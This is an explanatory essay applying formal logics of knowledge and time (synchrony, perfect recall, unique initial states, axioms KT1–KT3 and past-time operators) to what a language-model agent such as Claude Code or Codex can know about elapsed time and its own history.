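# What an AI agent can know about elapsed time and its own history: synchrony, perfect recall and real deployments

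## Runs, local states and the three assumptions

Logics of knowledge and time are formal languages for stating what an agent knows and how its knowledge changes as events happen. Computer scientists developed them to reason about networks of computers, but they apply equally well to AI agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop so that they can act on a computer as well as write text. Suppose a user asks an agent to run a large suite of tests. The agent starts the tests in the background and replies that they are running. The user later returns and asks how long ago the agent started the tests and what it has done since.

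Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can work this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, it can run a command in the background while the conversation continues. It immediately returns an identifier for the command and sends the output to a file that the agent can read later. The question about the agent's actions seems easy, because the text the agent works from contains a record of them. The question about the time is harder, because unless something has put a time of day into that text, it is word for word the same after an absence of five minutes as after one of five hours.

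An agent of this kind has four parts. The *model* takes in a text and produces a continuation. The *context* is the text it takes in, and the *context window* is the maximum length of that text. *Tools* are operations the model can request, such as running a command or reading a file. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as providing the tools and managing the context.

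Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness combines instructions, tool descriptions and the user's message into a prompt and sends it to the model, which either answers the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model answers. Each request is stateless, so the harness resends the whole conversation every time, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one. This changes when the conversation nears the limit of the context window and the harness replaces it with something shorter. Codex also adds a message about the local environment, which in Bolin's example gives the working directory and the name of the shell but not the time. While the user is away, the harness sends nothing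 and the model does not run, so the context contains no record of the wait.

### Points an agent cannot tell apart

Saying exactly what such an agent knows requires a model of its possible histories. The standard model comes from *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995). At any moment, each agent is in some *local state*, which contains all the information the agent has access to. The *environment* includes everything else that matters, such as messages in transit or the hour of the day. The *global state*, (sₑ, s₁, …, sₙ), consists of the state of the environment and the local states of the n agents.

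Time is measured in *ticks* of an external clock, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agents need not be able to read this clock. A *run* is a function r that gives the global state at each tick, so it describes one complete possible history. A *system* is a nonempty set of runs, made up of all the histories the analyst counts as possible. A *point* (r, m) is a run r together with a tick m, and statements are true or false at points.

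Two points are *indistinguishable* to an agent, written (r, m) ~ (r′, m′), when the agent has the same local state at both. They can lie on different runs or at different ticks of the same run. Knowledge, written K, then has a one-line definition:

Kφ is true at (r, m) if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, m′) such that (r, m) ~ (r′, m′).

With several agents, K and ~ carry a subscript for the agent concerned. One agent is enough here.

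The case of the tests makes a small system. Let a tick be one minute, let the agent's local state be its context, and let there be one run for each possible length of the user's absence. In the run rₖ the agent is in state a at tick 0, with the user's request in front of it. At tick 1 it has started the tests, which is state s. It stays in s until the user's question arrives k minutes later, at tick k + 1, and puts it in state q. The reply follows one tick after that, identical in all the runs, and the run ends there. (Fagin and colleagues let time go on for ever, but they note that little changes if it is finite.)

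At the points (r₅, 6) and (r₃₀₀, 301) the agent is in the same state, q. The statement "the tests started five minutes ago" is true at (r₅, 6) and false at (r₃₀₀, 301), so the agent does not know it, even on the run where it is true. The agent does know "I started the tests and have issued no command since", because that is true wherever the state is q. A more capable model with the same text would know no more about how many minutes had passed, because the text is consistent with any number.

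### Next, until, always and eventually

The definition of K compares points across runs. To talk about change along a single run, the logic adds temporal operators, of which four are usual:

| Formula | Reading | True at (r, m) when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ○φ | next φ | φ is true at (r, m + 1) |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at (r, m′) for some m′ ≥ m, and φ is true at every tick from m up to but not including m′ |
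| ◇φ | eventually φ | φ is true at (r, m′) for some m′ ≥ m |
| □φ | always φ | φ is true at (r, m′) for all m′ ≥ m |

"Next" and "until" are enough to define the other operators. ◇φ is short for *true* U φ, and □φ is short for ¬◇¬φ. "Always" and "eventually" both include the present tick. The formula φ U ψ is true only if ψ happens at some point, so if the tests hang forever, "the tests are running until they finish" is false, even though they are running at every tick.

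The order in which these operators are combined with K matters. Let f stand for "the tests have finished". Then K◇f means that the agent knows now that the tests will finish, while ◇Kf means that the agent will at some point know that they have finished. If the agent is sure that the tests will finish but never receives word of them, K◇f holds and ◇Kf does not. All four operators apply from the current point forward, whereas both of the user's questions are about the past. Fagin and colleagues note that one could add operators for the past, and omit them only to limit the notation.

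### Synchrony, perfect recall and a unique initial state

The definitions so far do not require a local state to reveal the time or preserve any information about the past. Three properties of this kind, which a system may or may not have, matter most here. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi formally define all three in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* and work out which axioms hold in the systems that have them.

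A system is **synchronous** if (r, m) ~ (r′, m′) always implies m = m′. The same local state never occurs at two different ticks, so the agent always knows what tick it is. This requires the state to change at every tick, even when nothing else happens. In Halpern's *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, for example, Alice tosses two coins one after the other, and Bob learns how the first one landed only after the second toss. After the first toss Bob has learned nothing about the coins, but if he is aware of time passing, his state must differ from his initial one, so Halpern adds a "tick" to it. A clock in the state has the same effect, and so does a diary that gains an entry at every tick, because the agent can tell the time from the diary's length. The agent with the tests is in state s at both tick 1 and tick 2 on most runs, so its system is not synchronous.

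An agent's *local-state sequence* at a point is the list of local states it has gone through so far on that run, with consecutive repetitions removed. The agent has **perfect recall** if its current local state determines this sequence, meaning that whenever (r, m) ~ (r′, m′), the sequence is the same at both points.

Because a local-state sequence omits consecutive repetitions, it records the order of an agent's states but not how long each lasted. Suppose an agent goes through the states l, l, l′, l, l from tick 0 to tick 4. Its local-state sequence at tick 4 is l, l′, l. An agent that spent one tick in each state would have the same sequence, and so would one that stayed in l′ for a year. Halpern explains that the omission is deliberate, because it lets the definition cover agents that forget nothing but are unaware of time passing, and so cannot distinguish three rounds in a state from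 one.

The sequence l, l′, l only illustrates the removal of repetitions, since an agent that went through those states would fail the test for perfect recall. It would be in state l at tick 0, when its sequence is l, and again at tick 4, when its sequence is l, l′, l, so the same state would have two different pasts. An agent with perfect recall can therefore never return to a state it has left. Its state has to keep accumulating history, much as a context does while the harness only appends to it. The agent with the tests has perfect recall, because in state q its sequence is a, s, q on every run. But that sequence is the same whether the user was away for five minutes or five hours, so the agent cannot tell how long it waited. In a synchronous system, an agent with perfect recall can also tell how long it waited, because no state ever repeats and its sequence has exactly one entry for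 each tick.

An agent can also have perfect recall without remembering everything it did. Fagin and colleagues describe a sender that transmits one bit over an unreliable line repeatedly until it receives an acknowledgement. They model its local state as the bit alone until the acknowledgement arrives, and then as the bit plus a record that it arrived. This sender has perfect recall by the definition because it remembers everything that was ever in its state, but its state never included how many times it sent the bit. (Game theorists use a slightly different notion, which requires players to recall the actions they took.) So perfect recall helps an agent answer "what have you done since?" only to the extent that each action was recorded in its local state when it happened. In Codex, each tool call is recorded because the harness appends the call and its result to the prompt.

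*Complete Axiomatizations* also gives an equivalent formulation of perfect recall. If an agent with perfect recall cannot exclude a run now, it could not have excluded that run at any earlier time. In other words, the agent never loses evidence that ruled out a possible history. This requires at least as many local states as there are distinct sequences the agent might go through, and over an unlimited stretch of time that number can be infinite. Fagin and colleagues call perfect recall typically unreasonable over long periods, though often a convenient idealization. A context window of fixed length, for example, can hold only finitely many different texts, so it cannot provide infinitely many local states.

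A system has a **unique initial state** if r(0) = r′(0) for all runs r and r′. Because r(0) is the global state, which includes the environment, this is stronger than requiring that the agent be unable to tell the runs apart at the start. Whether a deployed agent meets the condition depends partly on when its runs are defined to begin. If they begin after the harness has assembled the first prompt, their initial states differ with the user, folder and request. If they begin earlier, with a fixed configuration and before the user has typed anything, a single initial state is a fair description, and all later differences between runs come from events.

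### What a state implies and what an agent works out

Fagin and colleagues explicitly use K for knowledge that someone analysing the system ascribes to the agent from outside. They do not assume that the agent computes what it knows or could answer a question about it. Under this definition, an agent knows every valid formula and everything that follows logically from what it knows. This property is called *logical omniscience*, and no real system has it. Suppose that the context does contain times of day, with 14:07:31 beside the command that started the tests and 19:02:08, on the same date, beside the user's question. Then the agent knows, in the sense of K, that 4 hours, 54 minutes and 37 seconds have passed. Only an experiment can show whether a given language model would produce that figure.

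Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, build the difference into the formalism. They split an agent's local state into an algorithm and the data it works on. Given a statement φ and the data, the algorithm outputs "Yes" (the agent knows φ), "No" (the agent does not know φ, though φ may be true) or "?" (the agent cannot work out whether it knows φ). A new operator, X, represents this computed knowledge, so Xφ is true when the output is "Yes". In one of their examples, an expert and a novice blackjack player have seen the same cards, so they have the same knowledge under K but different knowledge under X.

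The algorithm is *sound* if it outputs "Yes" only if Kφ is true and "No" only if Kφ is false. If an agent uses a sound algorithm, Xφ implies Kφ. If the algorithm is also *complete*, meaning it never outputs "?", then X and K coincide. Soundness alone is a weak requirement, since an algorithm that always outputs "?" is sound.

Nothing guarantees that a language model is sound in this sense. When asked about the tests, it may reply "about ten minutes" even though its context doesn't imply that. Even if the reply is right, it is a guess, because the same context would have produced the same reply after five hours. K is an upper limit for a real model because it covers the statements that the model could get right on every run compatible with its state. A model may fall well short of this limit by making arithmetic errors or missing information in its own record.

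What the agent knows depends on which runs the analyst includes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stops a background command in unattended sessions when the command reaches its time limit. Suppose that the limit is one hour and the agent has just seen its tests still running in the background. On every run where that happens, less than an hour has passed since the tests started. So the agent knows that less than an hour has passed, even if the model has never received any information about the limit. The definition can also credit the agent with knowledge it would not have in practice, if the analyst leaves out runs on which a timestamp is wrong or someone has edited the log.

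### What counts as the state, and what a tick measures

Whether an agent counts as synchronous or as having perfect recall depends on the set of runs and on two modelling choices, neither of which has a single correct answer.

The local state is supposed to contain all the information to which the agent has access, but for software it can be unclear what counts as access. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which a log outside the context window keeps every event of a session, and the agent can retrieve parts of the log through a function. If the harness cuts old messages out of the context, the agent may have lost perfect recall if its local state is only the context, but it has forgotten nothing if its local state also includes the log. For any single step, it seems better to define the local state as the context alone, because the model computes its next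 output from the context and nothing else that varies between runs. The log is then part of the environment, and a tool call that reads it moves the agent into a new local state in which it knows more.

The computer's clock is in the same position as the log. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run, including one that prints the date. In state q the agent does not know how long the tests have been running. After reading the clock, it knows the present time, and it also knows the duration if the start time is recorded somewhere it can look, perhaps as the output file's creation date. On the narrow reading of the local state, then, "the agent does not know" often means that it has not looked yet. The agent is worse off if the information is not available anywhere it can look.

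The other choice is what counts as one tick of the model's clock, which need not measure real time. Fagin and colleagues suggest one tick for each bet or discard in a poker game. *Algorithmic Knowledge* treats the grain of time as a matter of convenience, provided that a tick lasts long enough for the agent's algorithm to finish. For a language-model agent, a tick might be a second, a generated token or a turn of the conversation. *Step-clock* time is measured in the agent's own turns or tokens, and *wall-clock* time is measured in seconds in the outside world, including idle periods.

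If each turn counts as one tick, the agent in the tests example is in state a at tick 0, s at tick 1 and q at tick 2 on every run, and the minutes become a feature of the environment. No state occurs at two different ticks, so the system is now synchronous. The agent knows that it is tick 2 and that it started the tests one tick ago. It still doesn't know how many minutes the user was away, which is what the user asked. The agent is the same in both descriptions, so anyone who calls an agent synchronous has to say which clock they are using.

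## What the axioms say about knowledge and the future

Suppose an agent knows that its tests will be over in ten minutes. Whether it knows, ten minutes later, that they are over depends on synchrony and perfect recall. Halpern and colleagues make this dependence exact. For most combinations of their assumptions, they give a list of axioms from which every general law of knowledge and time follows.

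A general law, in this sense, is a *valid* formula. A formula is valid for a class of systems if it is true at every point of every system in the class, whatever its letters stand for. An axiom system is *sound* for the class if it yields only valid formulas, and *complete* if it yields all of them. (In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, these terms describe an agent's algorithm instead.) Completeness is the stronger result here, because it guarantees that no law has been overlooked.

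### The base system

The base system combines S5, a standard logic of knowledge, with a standard logic of time. The labels K1 to K5 number the axioms, not agents.

| Label | Axiom or rule | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K1 | all tautologies of propositional logic | Ordinary logic holds. |
| K2 | Kφ ∧ K(φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ Kψ | The agent knows whatever follows from what it knows. |
| K3 | Kφ ⇒ φ | Whatever the agent knows is true. |
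| K4 | Kφ ⇒ KKφ | If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. |
| K5 | ¬Kφ ⇒ K¬Kφ | If the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not. |
| R1 | from φ and φ ⇒ ψ, infer ψ | One may draw consequences. |
| R2 | from φ, infer Kφ | The agent knows every law of the system. |
| T1 | ○φ ∧ ○(φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ ○ψ | Ordinary logic also holds at the next tick. |
| T2 | ○¬φ ⇔ ¬○φ | Each run has exactly one next tick. |
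| T3 | φ U ψ ⇔ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○(φ U ψ)) | "φ until ψ" is true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ until ψ" is true at the next tick. |
| RT1 | from φ, infer ○φ | A law holds at the next tick too. |
| RT2 | from φ′ ⇒ ¬ψ ∧ ○φ′, infer φ′ ⇒ ¬(φ U ψ) | If φ′ excludes ψ now and carries over to the next tick, ψ never comes. |

K4 and K5 follow from the definition of K, although they look like strong assumptions about self-awareness. The agent has the same local state at every point it cannot rule out, so it knows the same things at all of them. So if an agent's context does not determine how long a wait lasted, the agent "knows", in this sense, that it does not know the length.

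T2 treats time as deterministic, but only along a single run, and the agent may not know which run it is on. RT2 is a form of induction. For example, if a hung test is always unfinished now and still hung at the next tick, then a hung test will never finish.

None of these axioms contains both K and a temporal operator, yet Halpern and colleagues prove that the list is complete for the class of all systems. So in general no law connects what an agent knows at one tick with what it knows at the next. An agent may know now that something will be true forever and no longer know it at the next tick.

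### Why a clock adds no laws

Halpern and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that the same base system is complete for synchronous systems, for systems with a unique initial state, and for systems with both properties. So if agents need not have perfect recall, neither assumption makes any new formula valid, even though synchrony gives agents a clock.

This is consistent with a synchronous agent always knowing the tick, because no formula in the language means "it is tick 3". A letter p can stand for that statement in one system, and if the system is synchronous, p ⇒ Kp is true throughout it. But in another synchronous system, p could stand for "it is raining in Paris", which the agent may have no way of knowing. A valid formula must be true in every synchronous system, whatever its letters stand for, so p ⇒ Kp is not valid. An operator for the previous tick would change this, because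 a formula could then express "it is tick 3" by specifying how many ticks ago the system started.

A clock can still matter a good deal within a particular system. Fagin and colleagues describe a robot on a track with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. It starts at 0, moves forward at most one position per tick, and has a sensor that may be off by one in either direction. If the robot's local state is only the sensor reading, a reading of 4 means it could be at 3, 4 or 5. If the state also contains the tick, a reading of 4 at tick 3 means it must be at 3, since it cannot have moved any further. But this inference depends on the robot's speed and starting position, which a law for all synchronous systems cannot rely on.

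Synchrony adds no laws because adding a clock can leave the agent just as uncertain about its own history. Any system without synchrony, such as the one with the tests, can be made synchronous by adding a clock reading to the agent's state and copying every run many times, shifted earlier or later against the clock by every possible amount. If a copy starts late, blank states fill the gap, and if it starts early, its beginning is cut off. When the clock reads 301 and the agent is waiting for the user, it may have started the tests one tick ago or three hundred, because there is a shifted run for each case. The agent confuses exactly the same stages of its history as before. Since "next" and "until" never refer to the past, every formula keeps its truth value at the corresponding point, so any formula that fails in some system also fails in some synchronous one. Halpern and colleagues use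 a construction of this kind, in which a history can begin at any reading of the clock.

The agent in the shifted system can read the clock at any time, but it has no record of what the clock read when the tests began, so it lacks perfect recall.

The argument for a unique initial state is shorter. We add the same blank global state to the start of every run and shift everything else one tick later. All runs then begin in the same state, and formulas keep their truth values at the later ticks because no operator refers back to the blank state.

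### Two laws for agents that remember

With perfect recall, knowledge and time do interact. The simplest law of this kind is KT1:

K□φ ⇒ □Kφ

Under KT1, if the agent knows that φ will always be true, it will always know φ. Suppose an agent learns from a message that a company has shut down a server for good. With perfect recall, it will know at every later tick that the server is down. If the harness deletes the message and the agent has no other record, KT1 can fail.

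KT1 holds because, with perfect recall, the agent must have been in its present state at some earlier tick on any run it cannot rule out later. If the agent knows now that φ is true from here on, then φ is also true on that run from that tick onward. So φ is true at every point the agent will be unable to rule out.

KT1 covers only facts that last. Much of what an agent might want to track does not last, such as which stage a build has reached, and for such facts there is KT2:

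K○φ ⇒ ○Kφ

If the agent knows that φ will be true at the next tick, then at the next tick it will know φ. According to Fagin and colleagues, an agent that remembers everything and can keep track of time will notice that the tick has passed, and can then apply what it knew before. KT1 follows from KT2 and the base system.

The proof of KT2 uses both assumptions. Suppose K○φ is true at the point (r, m). To show that Kφ is true at (r, m + 1), consider any point (r′, m′) that the agent cannot distinguish from (r, m + 1).

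By synchrony, m′ = m + 1, and the agent's local-state sequence has exactly one entry for each tick. By perfect recall, the sequences at (r, m + 1) and (r′, m + 1) are the same. Their entries for tick m agree, so (r, m) ~ (r′, m). The agent knows ○φ at (r, m), so ○φ is true at (r′, m), and φ is true at (r′, m + 1). This holds for every point (r′, m + 1) that the agent cannot distinguish from (r, m + 1), so the agent knows φ at (r, m + 1). Therefore, ○Kφ is true at (r, m).

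A clock alone does not ensure that an agent keeps what it knows. Suppose an agent sees a coin land heads at tick 0, and its state at tick 1 contains only the clock reading. At tick 0 it knows that the coin will still show heads at tick 1, but when tick 1 comes it knows the time and has forgotten how the coin landed.

### The agent that waits

Memory without a clock is not enough either, and here the failure is less obvious, because the agent forgets nothing. Consider a system with a single run, on which the agent's local states are

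s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃, s₃, s₃, …

From tick 3 on, the agent stays in s₃. It has perfect recall, since its local-state sequence in s₃ is always s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃. Because there is only one run, the initial state is also unique, and the agent knows the entire history of its world, including the future. It can be unsure only of where it is in that history.

Let φ be "it is at least tick 4". At tick 3 the agent cannot tell whether it is tick 3 or any later tick. In every case the next tick is at least 4, so ○φ is true at all these points and the agent knows ○φ. At tick 4 the agent is still in s₃ and still cannot exclude tick 3, where φ is false, so it does not know φ and KT2 fails. It never comes to know φ, even though φ is true from tick 4 on.

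The failure is clearer from tick 2. State s₂ occurs only at that tick, so the agent knows what time it is and knows that φ will become true in exactly two ticks. Two ticks later, it cannot tell that φ has become true. KT1 still holds, because the agent in s₃ never knows that φ is true now and always will be, since as far as it can tell, it could still be tick 3.

The tests give a practical example. Suppose that they always take ten ticks, that the user stays away longer than that, and that nothing enters the agent's context when they end. At tick 0, with the request in its context, the agent knows that the tests will be over at tick 11. At tick 11 its context is word for word the same as at tick 1, when the tests had just begun, so it does not know that they are over. A message announcing the end would give it that knowledge by changing its state.

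### Perfect recall without a clock

KT2 fails for some agents with perfect recall, so it cannot be an axiom for all of them, but KT1 is sound for them all. Ladner and Reif discussed KT1 in 1986, and Fagin and colleagues conjectured in an early draft of their textbook that adding it to the base system would give a complete axiom system for agents with perfect recall. Van der Meyden (1994) disproved the conjecture in *Axioms for knowledge and time in distributed systems with perfect recall* and gave the first complete axiom system for these agents.

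Refuting a conjecture like this requires a system in which the base axioms and every instance of KT1 hold but some law of perfect recall fails. One such system describes a machine whose display reads *ready*, *repair* or *running*. From ready, the machine goes to running, either directly or through repair. After running it always returns to ready, and the cycle repeats forever. The system contains every such history, starting at any stage. The agent's local state is only the current reading, so the agent forgets each reading as soon as the next appears. A running stage is called *patched* if it comes after a repair.

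KT1 holds fairly trivially in this system. From any reading, the machine may go on to reach any stage, with any continuation. The agent can therefore know that a formula will always be true only if the formula is true at every point of the system, and in that case the agent will always know it. If the machine goes straight from ready to running, an agent with perfect recall would know that this running stage is not patched, since it saw no repair. This agent does not know that. KT1 holds despite this loss because it covers only what the agent knows will always be true, and the lost fact was temporary.

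KT3 does detect it. To state KT3, write Lφ for ¬K¬φ, which means that the agent considers φ possible:

Kφ₁ ∧ ○(Kφ₂ ∧ ¬Kφ₃) ⇒ L(Kφ₁ U (Kφ₂ U ¬φ₃))

Suppose the agent knows φ₁ now, and at the next tick it will know φ₂ but not φ₃. Then it must already consider possible a future in which it knows φ₁ for a while, then knows φ₂ until a tick at which φ₃ is false. More loosely, any situation the agent will be unable to exclude at the next tick must be reachable from one it cannot exclude now, through the same states of information in the same order.

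In the example, let φ₁ be "the display reads ready", φ₂ "the display reads running", and φ₃ "this stage is not patched". When the machine is about to go straight from ready to running, the left side of KT3 is true. The right side is false, because it requires a history that goes from ready to a patched running stage with no other reading in between, and a repair always intervenes.

KT3 uses "until" where KT2 uses "next" because an agent without a clock may spend different numbers of ticks in the same states on different runs. Van der Meyden's lecture slides *Properties of Knowledge and Time* give stretches of two such runs. In one, the agent's states are aaabbaacc. In the other, they are ab, then a long row of a's, then cc. Both become a, b, a, c when consecutive repeats are removed, but matching them tick by tick would pair a with b at the second tick.

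The proof that KT3 holds under perfect recall uses the same idea. If the agent will not know φ₃ at tick n + 1, then at that tick it will be unable to exclude some point (r′, n′) where φ₃ is false. Perfect recall leaves two possibilities. If the agent's state is the same at n and n + 1, it cannot exclude (r′, n′) at n either, and the right side of KT3 is immediately true. Otherwise, the run r′ has a stretch in which the agent is first in the state it has at n and then, from the following tick up to n′, in the state it has at n + 1. During that stretch it knows φ₁ and then φ₂, until φ₃ is false at n′.

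KT3 contains KT1 as a special case. If φ₁ and φ₂ are trivially true, KT3 reduces to ○¬Kφ₃ ⇒ ¬K□φ₃, which is equivalent to K□φ₃ ⇒ ○Kφ₃. Substituting □φ for φ₃ shows that K□φ carries over from each tick to the next, and KT1 follows by induction. The waiting agent violates KT2 but satisfies KT3. At tick 3, the agent is about to be unsure whether tick 4 has arrived, and it already considers it possible that tick 4 has not arrived.

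Halpern and colleagues prove that the base system with KT3 is complete for systems with perfect recall, and that the base system with KT2 is complete for systems with perfect recall and synchrony. Both results still hold if the system must also have a unique initial state. Putting a blank state in front of every run preserves synchrony and perfect recall, so a formula that fails in a system without a unique initial state also fails in a system with one.

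The dual of perfect recall is *no learning*. An agent does not learn if its present local state determines the sequence of its future states, with repetitions removed. A player who follows a fixed plan in a blindfold game has this property. In synchronous systems, the axiom for no learning is ○Kφ ⇒ K○φ, the converse of KT2. An agent violates this axiom whenever it reads a test result it could not have predicted.

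### The cost of reasoning about memory

A complete axiom system guarantees that every valid formula has a proof, but not that anyone can find the proof in reasonable time. Halpern and Vardi worked out in the 1980s how hard it is to decide whether a formula is valid, and Fagin and colleagues give the results in this form:

| Systems | One agent | Several agents | Several agents, with common knowledge |
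| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all systems, or all synchronous ones | PSPACE | PSPACE | exponential time |
| perfect recall, with or without synchrony | double-exponential time | nonelementary time | undecidable |

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Formulas about time alone are already that hard, so adding knowledge does not make the problem harder by this measure. Perfect recall does make it harder. For one agent, the time needed grows like 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ, where n is the length of the formula and c is a constant, and this is again true with or without a clock.

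With several agents, the time needed depends on a formula's depth, which rises with each nested switch from one agent's knowledge to another's. "Alice knows that Bob knows p" has depth two, and "Alice knows that Bob does not know that Alice knows q" has depth three. The time grows like a tower of exponents with one more 2 than the depth and a multiple of n at the top. *Nonelementary* means that no tower of fixed height bounds the time for all formulas.

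*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring systems while they run, explains how exponential growth arises in a closely related problem. To track what an agent with perfect recall knows, a program has to maintain the set of all situations compatible with the agent's observations so far. If there are k situations, there are 2ᵏ such sets. To track what a second agent knows about the first, the program needs sets of those sets, and each further layer adds another exponential.

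These are worst cases for a general question, whether a formula holds in every possible system. An agent with two timestamps in its context needs only subtraction to find the time between them. The complexity matters more to someone who wants to verify by machine that an agent's design never lets it lose a certain kind of knowledge. This problem, called *model checking*, concerns a single system, and some versions of it are more manageable. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) studies formulas that never switch between agents, in a language whose temporal operators can have numerical bounds. Assuming synchrony and perfect recall, it proves that model checking for these formulas takes exponential memory and that no algorithm can do essentially better.

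A group has *common knowledge* of φ if everyone in it knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. A few additional axioms for common knowledge are enough for a complete system when perfect recall is not assumed, but no complete axiom system exists for two or more agents with perfect recall, whether or not they have a clock (bottom right cell of the table).

The set of valid formulas here is too complex (technically, Π¹₁-complete) for any program to list. If a finite list of axioms and rules were sound and complete, a program could list the valid formulas by generating every possible proof and printing the formula it proves. So no finite list of sound axioms and rules is complete, and neither is an infinite list that a program could generate. This problem does not arise with a single agent, because common knowledge in a group of one is just knowledge.

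### Later work on agents without a clock

Computer scientists call a system *asynchronous* if its agents share no clock. Fagin and colleagues doubt that "next" even belongs in a language for such systems, since the point of asynchrony is that "the next tick" means nothing to the agents. They study agents that exchange messages with no limit on how long delivery takes. Such an agent may *stutter*, that is, stay in one state while time passes. This produces laws beyond those of perfect recall, for instance:

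K○Kφ ⇒ Kφ

If the agent knows that it will know φ at the next tick, it already knows φ. It cannot exclude a run on which its state stays the same for one more tick, and on that run it would know φ next only if it knew φ now. A parallel law, K◇Kφ ⇒ Kφ, holds for "eventually". Because its state may stay the same forever, the agent can never be certain that it will learn something it does not yet know. An agent waiting for a test result over such a connection may know that the tests will end, but it cannot know that it will ever receive the result.

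*Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025) applies this picture to programs whose parts, called threads, run at the same time. It defines what a thread can know in terms of the thread's history, which consists of its initial observation, its observation after each step it has taken itself, and its current observation. This history does not change while other threads act, so neither does the thread's knowledge. The thread is like the waiting agent, except that its history has an entry for each of its own steps, even those that leave its observation unchanged, whereas a local-state sequence drops repetitions. The thread can therefore count its own steps but cannot tell how much time passes between them. A language-model agent whose context records every turn is in much the same position.

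The two kinds of perfect recall, with and without a clock, also fit into one formalism. *Unifying Asynchronous Logics for Hyperproperties* (2024) translates a standard logic of knowledge and linear time, under either kind of recall, into a logic for comparing several runs. The translation takes time proportional to the length of the formula. Such a translation makes sense because K is already defined by comparing runs, and the two kinds of recall differ only in which pasts count as the same.

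*Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2025) instead treats sending a message and receiving it as separate events. Its example is a podcast that three friends listen to at different times. If there are only two friends, Alice and Bob, then once Alice has heard the first episode, she considers three histories possible: Bob has not heard it, he heard it before her, or he heard it after her. If Bob has heard nothing, the only history he considers possible is the one in which nobody has released anything.

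So Bob "knows" something false, and K3, the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, no longer holds in general. Balbiani and colleagues acknowledge that their operator is closer to consistent belief, and they plan a version in which agents allow for messages they have not received. Ignoring such messages lets them give a complete axiom system, though the system needs a rule with infinitely many premises. For an agent that waits on tool calls, this simplification seems wrong, because the agent would treat silence as proof that nothing had happened.

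Their method also requires at least two agents, because it relies on a formula that is true exactly when no message has yet been sent. With only one agent, no such formula exists, since every formula keeps its truth value after someone announces a triviality and the agent receives it. Similarly, the language of K, "next" and "until" cannot mark a tick. Balbiani and colleagues leave the axioms for the single-agent case open.

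## What changes when the logic can speak about the past

The user who left the tests running wants to know how long ago they started and what the agent has done since. "Next" and "until" cannot express either question, because they only look forward. An analyst can let a letter stand for "the tests started five ticks ago", but no law of the logic connects that letter to the start of the tests. Operators that look backwards can express both questions and this connection. With these operators, synchrony and a unique initial state also add laws to the logic, though neither adds any to the forward-looking language when agents may forget.

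### Yesterday and since

*Axioms for Logics of Knowledge and Past Time* (French, van der Meyden and Reynolds, 2005) adds two operators: a weak form of "yesterday" (Z below) and "since". The other three operators in the table are abbreviations.

| Formula | Reading | True at (r, m) when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zφ | weak yesterday φ | m = 0, or φ is true at (r, m − 1) |
| φ S ψ | φ since ψ | ψ is true at (r, m′) for some m′ ≤ m, and φ is true at every tick after m′ up to and including m |
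| Yφ, short for ¬Z¬φ | yesterday φ | m ≥ 1, and φ is true at (r, m − 1) |
| Pφ, short for *true* S φ | once φ | φ is true at (r, m′) for some m′ ≤ m |
| Hφ, short for ¬P¬φ | always so far φ | φ is true at (r, m′) for all m′ ≤ m |

Z and Y differ only at tick 0, which has no previous tick. There, Zφ is true and Yφ is false, whatever φ is. So Z *false* is true only at tick 0 and can be used to mean "it is tick 0". Y Z *false* then means "it is tick 1", and each further Y raises the tick number by one.

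In the tests example, let b mean "the agent starts the tests", which is true at tick 1 on every run, and let c mean "the agent issues a command". "The tests started five minutes ago" becomes YYYYYb, and "the agent has issued no command since" becomes ¬c S b. When the user's question arrives, the agent still knows only the second statement. The new operators let the logic express the question, but they don't add information to the agent's context.

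The axioms for the past mostly mirror those for the future, except that time has a first tick and no last one. *Linear Temporal Justification Logics with Past Operators* (Ghari, 2018) lists them. The axiom P Z *false* means that there was a tick 0. Two more, φ ⇒ ○Yφ and φ ⇒ Z○φ, connect the past and future operators. The second uses the weak operator Z because it would fail at tick 0 with Y.

French and colleagues also have a practical reason to include the past in the logic. A *knowledge-based program* contains instructions that depend on what the agent knows, such as "if you know that the build has failed, stop". Such a program may have no implementation, exactly one, or several. It has exactly one if the system is synchronous and its conditions refer only to the past. In that case, roughly, what the agent knows at a tick depends only on behaviour up to that tick, so a programmer can work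 out the behaviour one tick at a time. A condition about the future may depend on what the program does later.

### Knowledge about the start

For a unique initial state, French and colleagues require only that each agent's local state at tick 0 is the same on all runs. The environment may differ. Their axiom UIS, written here for one agent, is:

H(Z *false* ⇒ Kφ) ⇒ KH(Z *false* ⇒ φ)

If the agent knew φ at tick 0, it knows now that φ was true at tick 0. At tick 0 the agent could not rule out any run, so it could know φ only if φ was true at the start of every run. φ was therefore true at tick 0 of every run the agent now considers possible. The same reasoning applies to several agents: if any one of them knew φ at tick 0, all of them now know that φ was true then.

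The axiom does not require memory. Suppose a harness always starts its agent in an empty folder. Hours later, when nothing from the beginning is left in the context, the agent still knows, in the sense of K, that the folder was empty at the start, because this is true on every run. Now suppose instead there are two initial states, one with an empty folder and one with a full one, and both lead to the same state at tick 1. An agent that started with the empty folder knows this at tick 0 but not at tick 1, so UIS fails.

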